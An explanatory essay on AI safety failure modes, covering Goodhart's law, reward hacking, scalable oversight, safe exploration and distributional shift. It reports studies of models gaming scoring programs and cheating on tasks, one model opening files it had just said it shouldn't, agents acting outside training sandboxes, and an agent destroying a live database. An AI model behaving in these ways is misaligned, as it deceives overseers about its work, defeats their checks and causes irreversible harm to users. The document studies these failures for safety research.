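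- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship fails. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict storm damage.
- **Causal.** Somebody acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who changes the marks doesn't make the pupils learn more.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other goals exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

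The regressional version of Goodhart's law is the mildest. Suppose a score is the sum of the goal and noise, which are independent and follow bell curves of the same width centered on zero. An option that scores 4 is then worth only 2 on average, but one that scores 1 is worth only 0.5, so choosing the higher score is still right. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that the original law was about this case and finds the "adversarial" category too broad to be very useful.

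In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which optimizing a measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Reward hacking as a safety problem concerns the strong law. They prove that which law holds depends on how often very large gaps between the goal and the measure occur. If such gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error.

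The four versions also overlap. The robot that switches off its camera is a causal case because it manipulates the measure directly. It is also an adversarial case because, as in the cobra example, the designer gave it an incentive to do so. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the versions often occur together.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied these ideas to language models trained against a learned judge. Informative answers tend to be long, so the judge may come to favour length, and training then makes answers longer but no better. According to the paper, adversarial effects were not expected in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the judge on purpose, but by 2025 o3 was rewriting evaluation programs.

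### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when optimising a proxy is safe. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward of policy π under two different reward functions. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function is hackable with respect to the true reward function if moving from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable.

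Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 by either measure, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the worse robot higher.

A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine days out of ten gets, on average, a proxy reward of 0.9 and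 a true reward of 1.9.

The main theorem generalizes this to sets that include all policies, even random ones. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Otherwise, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, small changes in these frequencies can raise its value under one reward function and lower it under the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best are considered.

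Under the original theorem, however, a finite list of policies always has a useful proxy that is unhackable and doesn't just copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any reward function that distinguishes the policies ranks them in one order or its exact reverse.

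Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no dishwashing robot will find that policy by accident. A hackable proxy also does not necessarily lead to hacking.

A bigger drawback for classification is that the definition also covers ordinary side effects. In the vase example, the proxy ranks the shortcut above the long route and the true reward ranks them the other way round, so the proxy counts as hackable.

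*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to everyday use, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states exactly. The proxy has to be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the three-room house, a reference robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room earns an average true reward of 1.5. A robot rewarded only for the attic cleans it and stops, earning a true reward of 1, so the proxy is hackable. But a robot that breaks a valuable enough vase also earns less than the reference robot, so this definition, like the earlier one, doesn't separate side effects from reward hacking. The engineer still has to ask whether the robot did the intended job.

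### How often current models do it

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 hacked in every run. METR suspects the difference is partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder. To find cases, METR looked at suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had a second model flag HCAST transcripts, then checked the results by hand. When it compared the two methods on an older model's runs, each missed cases the other caught, so the true rates may well be higher.

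The model often seemed aware of what it was doing. After producing one of these plans, o3 responded 10 out of 10 times that the plan did not match the user's intention. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tested this, and it hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences. Wording can matter, though. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 hacked in 10 of 10 runs, but in only 3 of 10 after a more situational instruction.

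Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for the cause in training. They compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where the models could exploit the task. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average it rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which is consistent with much of this training using coding and mathematics problems. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

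*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of cheating. It tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, mostly by planting a clue that led to the answer. For instance, an agent might have to work out from a photograph where it was taken, while the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to open the file counts as cheating. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step.

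These averages cover wide variation between tasks and between software setups. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in a drawing competition but always cheated at menial computation. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6 per cent of the time when run in its maker's own software and 96.6 per cent in a general-purpose alternative, so a rate describes a model together with its software. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues on matched tasks and also acted on fewer of those they found, which suggests that better searching is not the only reason for the increase.

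Amodei and colleagues proposed something similar in 2016, called "trip wires": planted weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. They worried that a capable agent would recognize the trip wires and behave well just for the test. This doesn't seem to have distorted the measurement so far, since Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty.

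### What hacking in training leads to

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether a model that learns to hack also changes in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment's design and repeats it at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's researchers gave a model knowledge of some possible hacks, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in tests unrelated to those tasks.

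The replication used four open models and about 70,000 invented documents, and its results were uneven. One small model, Olmo 7B, misbehaved in 65 per cent of runs on a test about framing a colleague, but in 5.5 per cent or fewer on three other tests. Two models never learned to hack from the documents alone. In two of the four, the documents raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning and did not become more broadly misaligned. The wider effect appears to be real in Anthropic's setting, but these results leave it unclear how much comes from hacking and how much from training on documents about hacking.

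### One name, several mechanisms

In 2016, reward hacking mainly meant an agent exploiting a faulty reward. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests. METR's explanation is that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried the behavior over to tasks that looked similar. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that people use "reward hacking" both for exploitation during training and for any exploitation of an evaluation. To avoid confusing the two, they call what they measure "deployment-time specification gaming."

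In a well-known early case, an agent in a boat-racing game had no concept of a race and circled to collect bonus points, ignoring the course. A newer model like o3 can explain what the user wanted and still do something else, so a clearer description of the task may not help much.

*CheatBench* uses the term even more broadly. Phan and colleagues count failed attempts to cheat as cheating, and one of their tasks forbids the agent from using code for a calculation that code would get right. An agent that breaks this rule has been dishonest about how it worked, but its answer may still be correct.

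"Reward hacking" is therefore best understood as a failure mode, meaning what an observer sees, and it has more than one mechanism. An agent may get a good score without doing the job because the reward in training was faulty, or because it habitually chases scores in later use. These causes need different repairs. If an agent exploits a bug in the scoring program during training, engineers can fix the bug. METR prefers this to punishing the agent, since punishment may teach it to hack in ways that nobody notices. If an agent with the habit later exploits a customer's scoring program, fixing that program stops the one exploit but doesn't remove the habit.

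## Scalable oversight

Designers often settle for a flawed scoring program because a thorough check would take too much time or money. *Scalable oversight*, the middle branch of the 2016 scheme, is about keeping a system well behaved when the designer can recognise good behaviour but lacks the resources to check for it often.

In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the right objective for an office-cleaning robot is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office in detail. If training takes 5,000 cleaning sessions and each inspection takes three hours, inspecting the office after every session would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. The designer can save time by inspecting thoroughly but rarely, or by judging every session with a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

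### Learning from a few rewards

Amodei and colleagues formalise the problem as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent works through many episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. It sees its reward in only a small fraction of them but is evaluated on its performance in all of them. As a first experiment, they propose showing the reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes of a simple control task and testing whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode.

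Rare inspection does not change the objective. Let Rᵢ be the total reward in episode i, and let cᵢ be 1 if someone inspects that episode and 0 if not. The average over the inspected episodes is

Ĵ = (c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + c_N R_N) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

If the inspector chooses episodes at random and the robot behaves the same whether or not anyone inspects, this estimate is right on average, but noisier. When the inspector checks one episode in ten, the typical error is about three times as large as with full inspection.

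Engineers can simply discard the other nine episodes and run ordinary reinforcement learning on what is left, but this crude approach takes roughly ten times as many sessions. The research problem is how to use those nine. The robot can learn from them how the office works, even without knowing how well it did. Engineers can also train a second model to predict the missing rewards, and give less weight to predictions it is unsure of. In the active version of the problem, the agent chooses which episodes to have inspected, so it can ask about the session with the concert ticket rather than yet another session with an empty wastebasket.

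Much of this involves finding proxies and learning when to trust them. The robot might discover that asking someone "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection fairly well, and that looking for visible dirt predicts the person's answer. Amodei and colleagues hoped that occasional thorough inspections would also encourage openness, because a robot that hides dirt under the rug makes people's quick answers a less reliable guide to its real reward, and it needs that guide. This was an argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes that a thorough inspection would find the hidden dirt.

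### From too expensive to too difficult

In the office examples from 2016, more money would solve the problem, because a company could hire enough inspectors to check every object before the robot threw it away. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues wanted methods that would extend to tasks "too complex for humans to evaluate directly". Similarly, *Reward Model Benchmarking for Scalable Oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when it is "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge". "Efficiently" could still include the older cases, where checking is possible but expensive, but on the same page AISI expects people to be unable to evaluate AI systems on some high-stakes tasks at all.

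The two meanings differ in whether more time would help the same people. Given unlimited time, they could eventually check every line of a long program, but they might never be able to tell whether a research plan will prevent harm from AI systems that don't exist yet. Many cases fall in between, since a reviewer with ten years could first get a doctorate in the subject.

Also in 2016, Taylor and colleagues argued for working on the harder version of the problem. In their example, a novel-writing program plagiarises in a way that its reader would miss. Researchers still disagree strongly about whether the harder problem is within reach. In a public debate in August 2026, Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions would be unable to align superhuman systems. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

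### Stretching human judgement

A *learned reward model* lets a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of training. In the 2018 version by Leike and colleagues, the user gives feedback on some of the agent's behaviour, a model learns from it to predict what the user wants, and the predictions serve as the agent's reward. This assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, though they think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. Developers now routinely train language models this way. A known weakness is that the reward model is itself a proxy, so an agent can learn to earn more reward with answers that are longer but no better.

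*Recursive assistance*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeatedly uses agents trained with a reward model to help the user evaluate the next agent, whose task is harder. For instance, an engineer judging a bridge design might use one assistant that recalculates the loads and another that looks for weak joints, after training each on work the engineer could check unaided. Mistakes by the early assistants could spread to every agent trained with their help. Researchers are still pursuing the idea of an AI assistant for overseers. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan for a model that learns from a large collection of experiments on another AI model and then answers questions about it, such as whether the other model is reward hacking on a given input.

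In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would have missed it alone. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on telling genuine research code from subtly sabotaged copies, which people do badly. Debate gave an AI judge little or no advantage over working alone. Dividing the search among many agents did somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance. The work is unfinished and covers one benchmark, so it is weak evidence against debate in general.

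In *weak-to-strong* training, the supervisor knows less than the system it trains. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested this with a small language model standing in for the human supervisor and GPT-4 for a future system. GPT-4 trained on the small model's error-prone labels did better than the small model, though generally worse than when it was trained on correct labels. The result is now dated, and the comparison was always loose, because the researchers could check GPT-4's performance against correct answers that a person supervising a system beyond human ability would not have.

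### How well AI models judge research

Several of these proposed methods use an AI model as a judge, so it matters how well models judge work that has no known correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well they judge proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' choices on 60 per cent of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

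Fable 5 matched about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60 per cent, which is not much better than guessing. Guessing would match about 46 on average, and luck could easily move that by nine either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so one of them might well have scored that high by luck. There is some evidence of real skill, because Fable 5 rose from 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort to 60 per cent at its highest, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But none of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance.

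Some of the errors had visible causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Models given examples of researchers' earlier choices often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described this difficulty, in which a learner with few true labels has to work out which proxies to trust. If one of these models supplied the reward in training, an agent could probably raise its score by sticking closely to the question, whether or not the research was good.

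The human figure of 77 per cent measures agreement among people on the clearest cases. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They had about six minutes for each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues from another pair only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, agreement reached 68 per cent, but only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The 77 per cent comes from the benchmark, which keeps confident judgements where the two scores differ by at least two points out of five. Nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which would have made better research.

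More time and effort would reduce some of this disagreement. Six minutes is not long for an inspection, and discussion can catch a misreading. But Baig and colleagues also point out that research on misaligned AI often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, with no ground truth to compare the forecasts against; longer inspections would not provide one.

Models do much better on tasks where results can be measured. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

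*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the compute gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best human attempt at each task.

These results don't isolate the effect of having a measurable answer, because *TasteVal* gives the model its research problem, whereas *TASTE* requires judging which proposal is worth pursuing, and the two benchmarks tested different models. Still, the contrast is a bad sign for oversight by AI judges, which would be most useful on work that has no score.

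### A third mechanism or a cause of the first two?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) seems to classify scalable oversight in two ways. It gives oversight its own category, between wrong objectives and poor learning. But it also says that the gap between an easily evaluated signal and the true objective makes side effects and reward hacking worse, and at one point it counts oversight, "to a lesser extent", among the problems that arise from a wrong objective.

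Costly evaluation can be classed as a cause of the first two problems. A cleaning robot whose objective is "no visible dirt" may sweep dirt under the rug. An engineer who studied the robot could not tell whether the designer chose that objective to save money, because they were in a hurry, or because they didn't think of rugs. In the IEC's terms, the expense is a failure cause and the wrong objective is the mechanism. If expense counted as a mechanism, haste and ignorance would need their own categories too.

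The argument for a third mechanism rests on the case of a designer who inspects thoroughly but rarely. As the averaging formula shows, inspecting at random does not change the objective. A robot that throws out tomorrow's concert ticket has guessed wrongly from the few answers it received. It did not game its score, so this is not reward hacking. Nor is it a side effect, because keeping people's belongings was part of the objective.

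Another argument on this side is about correction. The designers of the boat-racing game could watch the boat going in circles and change the reward. Designers who lack the resources to watch a system, or can't understand what it is doing, can't make that kind of correction, so faults of every kind survive. Failing to correct a fault is a different process from creating one, and preventing it requires different engineering.

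This point about correction seems right, but it concerns finding faults, which later schemes classify separately under assurance. The concert ticket example is less convincing. It shows that some oversight failures don't belong with wrong objectives, but having too few answers to learn from is a shortage of training data, which already belongs in the last branch. Sorting by mechanism therefore divides the middle branch between the other two, with failures from easily collected signals going under wrong objectives and failures from rare inspections under poor learning.

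Anything that makes good judgement easier to obtain helps with both halves, which is a sound reason to have a research field called scalable oversight. This shared remedy is less useful to an engineer explaining an accident, who still has to find out whether the robot learned the wrong thing or learned the right thing from too few examples.

The newer meaning of "scalable oversight" puts the problem in a different category. If nobody can judge the work accurately, however long they take, more inspection would not help, and training has to rely on what a limited judge approves of. A system with unlimited data could learn to win that approval perfectly and still do harm. Under the scheme's rule, this is a wrong objective.

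## Unsafe exploration and distributional shift

The last branch of the 2016 scheme covers harm from a system that has the right objective but too little information. *Unsafe exploration* is harm a system causes while trying actions to learn their effects, as when a robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* is a difference between a system's training data and the data it encounters in use, as when a robot trained in a factory encounters an office pet.

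The abstract of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes both problems as undesirable behaviour "during the learning process". That fits unsafe exploration, as when a cleaning robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It usually doesn't fit distributional shift, as when a robot trained on factory floors is moved to an office and tries to wash a pet. The second accident happens after training, so the training records would show only that the robot cleaned factory floors well.

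### Why trial and error is dangerous

An agent explores when it takes an action that doesn't look best given what it knows, in order to learn what the action does. A cleaning robot that never explored would keep using the first way of mopping that worked.

With the simplest method, *epsilon-greedy*, an agent usually takes the action it rates best but takes a random action in a small fraction of steps, ε. Suppose ε is 1 in 20 and the robot always has 20 actions to choose from, one of which puts the mop in the outlet. The chance of an accident from random exploration is then 1 in 400 at each step and 92 per cent over 1,000 steps. With ε at 1 in 200, the chance reaches 92 per cent after 10,000 steps.

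Another method, *R-max*, treats any action the agent hasn't tried enough as if it would bring the highest possible reward. This works well for learning a video game, where a bad move might lose a few points. In an office, it gives a robot a strong reason to try the untested outlet. Amodei and colleagues warn that exploring according to a consistent plan could do even more harm than acting at random. A robot testing a plan might carry a bucket of water all the way to the server room, whereas random movements would be unlikely to take it that far.

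Unsafe exploration can look just like a side effect. Suppose a robot causes a short circuit. If its objective heavily penalizes short circuits, the robot didn't know what its action would do, and it won't cause another once it has learned the result. But if the objective doesn't penalize them, the objective is wrong, and the robot will cause another whenever that saves time.

### Exploring with less risk

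Designers can often forbid the worst actions. For example, they can program a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues wanted a more general approach. They give the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs to know very little about tigers to see which is safer.

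One approach is to have the agent maximise a *risk-sensitive criterion*. Suppose one way of mopping always earns 10. Another earns 12, except that one time in a thousand it causes a short circuit and loses 500, so it earns about 11.5 on average. An agent that maximises the average picks the second way, while an agent that maximises the worst case picks the first. But the agent needs some idea that short circuits are possible before it has caused one.

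Demonstrations can supply that kind of knowledge. An agent that starts by copying an expert may not need to explore at all. If it does, the designer can limit how far it strays from the expert's behavior. Simulation lets the agent make mistakes where they do no damage, but Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators leave things out.

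The designer can also let the agent explore freely within bounds where any mistake is recoverable. A drone high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a safer program has time to take over. With a good enough model of the drone, the designer can even allow a dive, as long as the safer program could still pull out of it.

Asking a person to approve risky actions runs into the oversight problem, since an exploring agent may take too many actions, or act too fast, for anyone to judge. The agent would have to identify which actions need approval and find something safe to do while it waits.

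Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine several of these ideas. Their agent has a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for doing damage, and its expected total cost must stay within a budget d in every episode. They call this the crux of safe exploration: poor performance is tolerable while an agent learns, but poor safety isn't. The agent also has a cautious policy, learned from earlier data or a simulator, that is safe but not very good. Before each step, it checks whether

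C + Q(s, a) < d

Here C is the cost so far, and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the cautious policy. (The full version discounts later costs.) The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may try an action with an estimate of 5, but it switches to the cautious policy if the estimate is 7. The penalty shrinks as the agent gathers data, which lets the agent try more actions.

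Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps the agent within budget with high probability throughout learning, and they tested it in simulated benchmarks and on physical hardware. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the agent's model estimates its own uncertainty correctly. The method also requires someone to specify the costs. Wendl and colleagues report that, across the field, methods with guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that can handle such tasks typically fail to ensure safety during learning.

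### Agents that train in sandboxes

Developers of agents built on language models rely heavily on simulation, training the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off copy of the kind of system it will later use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "safe exploration" among the reasons, since live databases and websites can't withstand an agent's trial and error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such agents, calls for a sandbox without exception, since an exploring agent with access to a real delete button could press it ten thousand times overnight.

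A sandbox helps only if it contains the agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a team at Alibaba learned from firewall alerts that its agents had acted unsafely outside the intended sandbox during training, without any instruction to do so. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that, after several security incidents, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, but can't yet isolate them completely because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

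Developers often stop training an agent once they deploy it, so it no longer explores in the 2016 sense. It may still try a command to see what happens, and on a live system the result can be permanent. It can also be wrong about which system it is on. Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security news site that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test environment and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

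Sandboxes turn part of the exploration problem into a problem of distributional shift. If an agent deletes a database in training, engineers restore the copy, but on a live system a company may lose its records. The accident belongs in this branch if the agent learned in training to be careful with real data but failed to recognise that the data were real. In that case, a clear label on the live system might have prevented it. If nothing in training discouraged deleting data, the objective was wrong, and the label might make no difference.

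The safeguards for live systems mostly repeat the 2016 ideas. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a check that runs each proposed action in a copy of the current state and applies it to the live system only if the outcome passes the safety rules. In one example, the check catches an agent about to publish a document that still contains information it should have removed. *What Broke & Why* adds limits on how much an agent may do and how fast, and human approval for risky actions.

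Some agents can also stop and ask without an outside check. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, includes a booking task that omits important details. The safe agent looks up options freely but asks about the group, the payment method and the date before it books anything.

All of these safeguards have gaps. A copy of an email system can show that a message is going to the wrong customer, but not what the customer will do after reading it. An agent that asks for approval only before risky actions has to recognise which actions are risky, even on systems unlike any it trained on.

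### When deployment differs from training

Suppose the cleaning robot photographs objects on the floor and decides whether each is rubbish. Each photograph x has a right answer y, either "rubbish" or "keep". The *training distribution* p₀ gives how often each pair (x, y) occurs in the training data, and the *deployment distribution* p* gives how often it occurs in use. Amodei and colleagues want a system that usually does well under p* and can detect when it is doing badly.

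Say the robot is wrong about 2 per cent of objects in offices and 30 per cent in factories. The company tests it on photographs in the same proportions as the training data, 90 per cent from offices and 10 per cent from factories. Its customers turn out to be half offices and half factories. The overall error rates are

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

The error rate more than triples although the robot is the same, because the 4.8 per cent was measured correctly but on a different mixture.

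The company can correct the figure without labelling any new photographs if it makes the *covariate shift* assumption:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

This means the mix of photographs may change, but the right answer for any given photograph stays the same. The company can then use *importance weighting*, which multiplies each old example by p*(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of that photograph's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If the photographs from each kind of building are otherwise similar in training and use, a factory photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and an office photograph gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In 1,000 test photographs, the robot makes 18 errors in offices and 30 in factories. The weighted total is 18 × 0.56 + 30 × 5, or about 160 errors in 1,000, which matches the 16 per cent. The company can also retrain the robot with these weights, so that mistakes in factories count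 for more.

Importance weighting works badly when the two distributions are far apart. If only one of the 1,000 test photographs came from a factory, it would have a weight of 500. The estimated error would be about 1 per cent if the robot got that photograph right and about 51 per cent if it got it wrong. If there were no factory photographs, the weight would be infinite and there would be no photograph to apply it to.

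The assumption itself is a bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of the photographs show flattened cardboard boxes, which the robot has always correctly thrown away. The new customers reuse their boxes, so throwing them away is now a mistake. The photographs look the same as before, so the weights don't change and the estimate stays at 16 per cent, but the real error rate is now 26 per cent. Language can change in the same way. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive.

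No number of unlabelled photographs would reveal the change, which is why Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption untestable. The company could check it by asking the new customers which objects they want to keep, but with enough answers it could measure the error rate directly and wouldn't need the assumption.

Other assumptions are easier to test. The company could assume that rubbish looks the same everywhere but that some buildings have more of it. That assumption is false if no mixture of the old rubbish and belongings could produce the photographs from the new buildings. But Amodei and colleagues warn that such methods are even more fragile when the designer's model of the data is wrong.

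### Confident errors

A robot with a 30 per cent error rate in factories may do little harm if it leaves alone whatever it is unsure about. Suppose it asks a person whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent. If it is 99 per cent confident that a worker's cardboard box is rubbish, it will throw the box away without asking. The company may not hear about the mistake until a customer complains. By then, the robot may have made the same mistake hundreds of times.

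Systems are often highly confident about unfamiliar inputs, partly because a typical classifier divides 100 per cent of its confidence among a fixed set of labels. A robot whose only labels are "rug", "floor" and "furniture" has to classify a cat as one of these, and it may not spread its confidence evenly. The 2016 paper reports that some of its authors had seen this in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings were often highly confident in wrong transcriptions of noisy ones.

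Silent errors can also defeat the safeguards meant to catch them. A hospital might send a system's low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor, but a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence would not be sent. A robot might check that its route is clear before moving, but if the check uses the same camera software that fails to recognise a kneeling worker, it will miss the worker too.

Engineers can sometimes estimate a classifier's error rate without knowing the right answers, by making assumptions about its errors. Suppose two classifiers each decide whether an object is rubbish, are equally accurate, make mistakes independently, and are right more often than wrong. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of objects, so engineers who see 18 per cent disagreement can infer the 10 per cent error rate. But if both learned from the same photographs,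 they may both confidently mistake cardboard boxes for rubbish, and the estimate would be far too low because it doesn't count errors on which they agree.

Detecting an unfamiliar input is also a different problem from predicting a failure. A robot may do fine in a room with strange lighting and fail in a familiar one. *VLA-Scope* (2026), which studies robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions, uses separate predictors for unfamiliar inputs and failures. Even a correct warning is useful only if the system can respond safely. It could ask a person or move closer for a better look, but a car at a junction may not have time for either.

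Distributional shift can also reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal, which it pursues competently while still recognising its surroundings correctly. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* if training rewarded the right goal.

### Has scale solved the problem?

One suggestion from 2016 was to train on many different distributions, in the hope that a system that works on all of them will also work on a new one. Today's large models take this approach very far. Their training data include much of the public web, so many inputs that would have been unfamiliar to a 2016 system are familiar to them.

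*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale training has generally made models more robust to distributional shift than earlier designs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that language models have some resilience to mild shifts, but that their performance can drop abruptly under severe ones, such as a move to another language or highly specialised jargon.

The shifts that still cause trouble are often ordinary. According to research cited in the Gemini paper, language models struggle with long documents and long conversations. The paper studies *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and they struggled in the same settings. For models that work with images, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that strong results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images, charts, documents or unusual lighting.

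Standard tests are a poor guide to how much of the problem remains, because they mostly use familiar kinds of data. *OODBench* (2026) criticizes several popular benchmarks for image-and-text models on these grounds and offers a new one built around covariate shift. High scores on the older tests are only weak evidence of good performance on unfamiliar inputs.

Controlling what a model learns from is a more direct way to study scale. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), researchers trained image-and-text models without examples of certain concepts, then asked them to name the main object in pictures of those concepts. The large-scale models did better than the smaller ones, but were right only 19.6 per cent of the time on average in a test that allowed only very short answers. They recognised pizza far more often than anything else, but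 the researchers couldn't tell whether scale had helped or whether some examples of pizza had slipped into the training data.

The same doubt applies more strongly to the largest commercial models. When a model handles a strange-looking input well, it may have generalised, or it may have seen thousands of similar examples in training. Which of these happened matters much more to a developer trying to predict how the model will handle the next strange input than to a user whose input it handled correctly.

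More data may also be slow to remove the rarest failures. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that should ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt, mounted on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. At the time, even models trained on petabytes of driving data were not robust to unusual road scenes like these. Driving systems have improved since, but there are still more odd combinations than anyone can collect. As errors become rarer, people have less reason to keep checking, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

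## Specification problems and robustness problems

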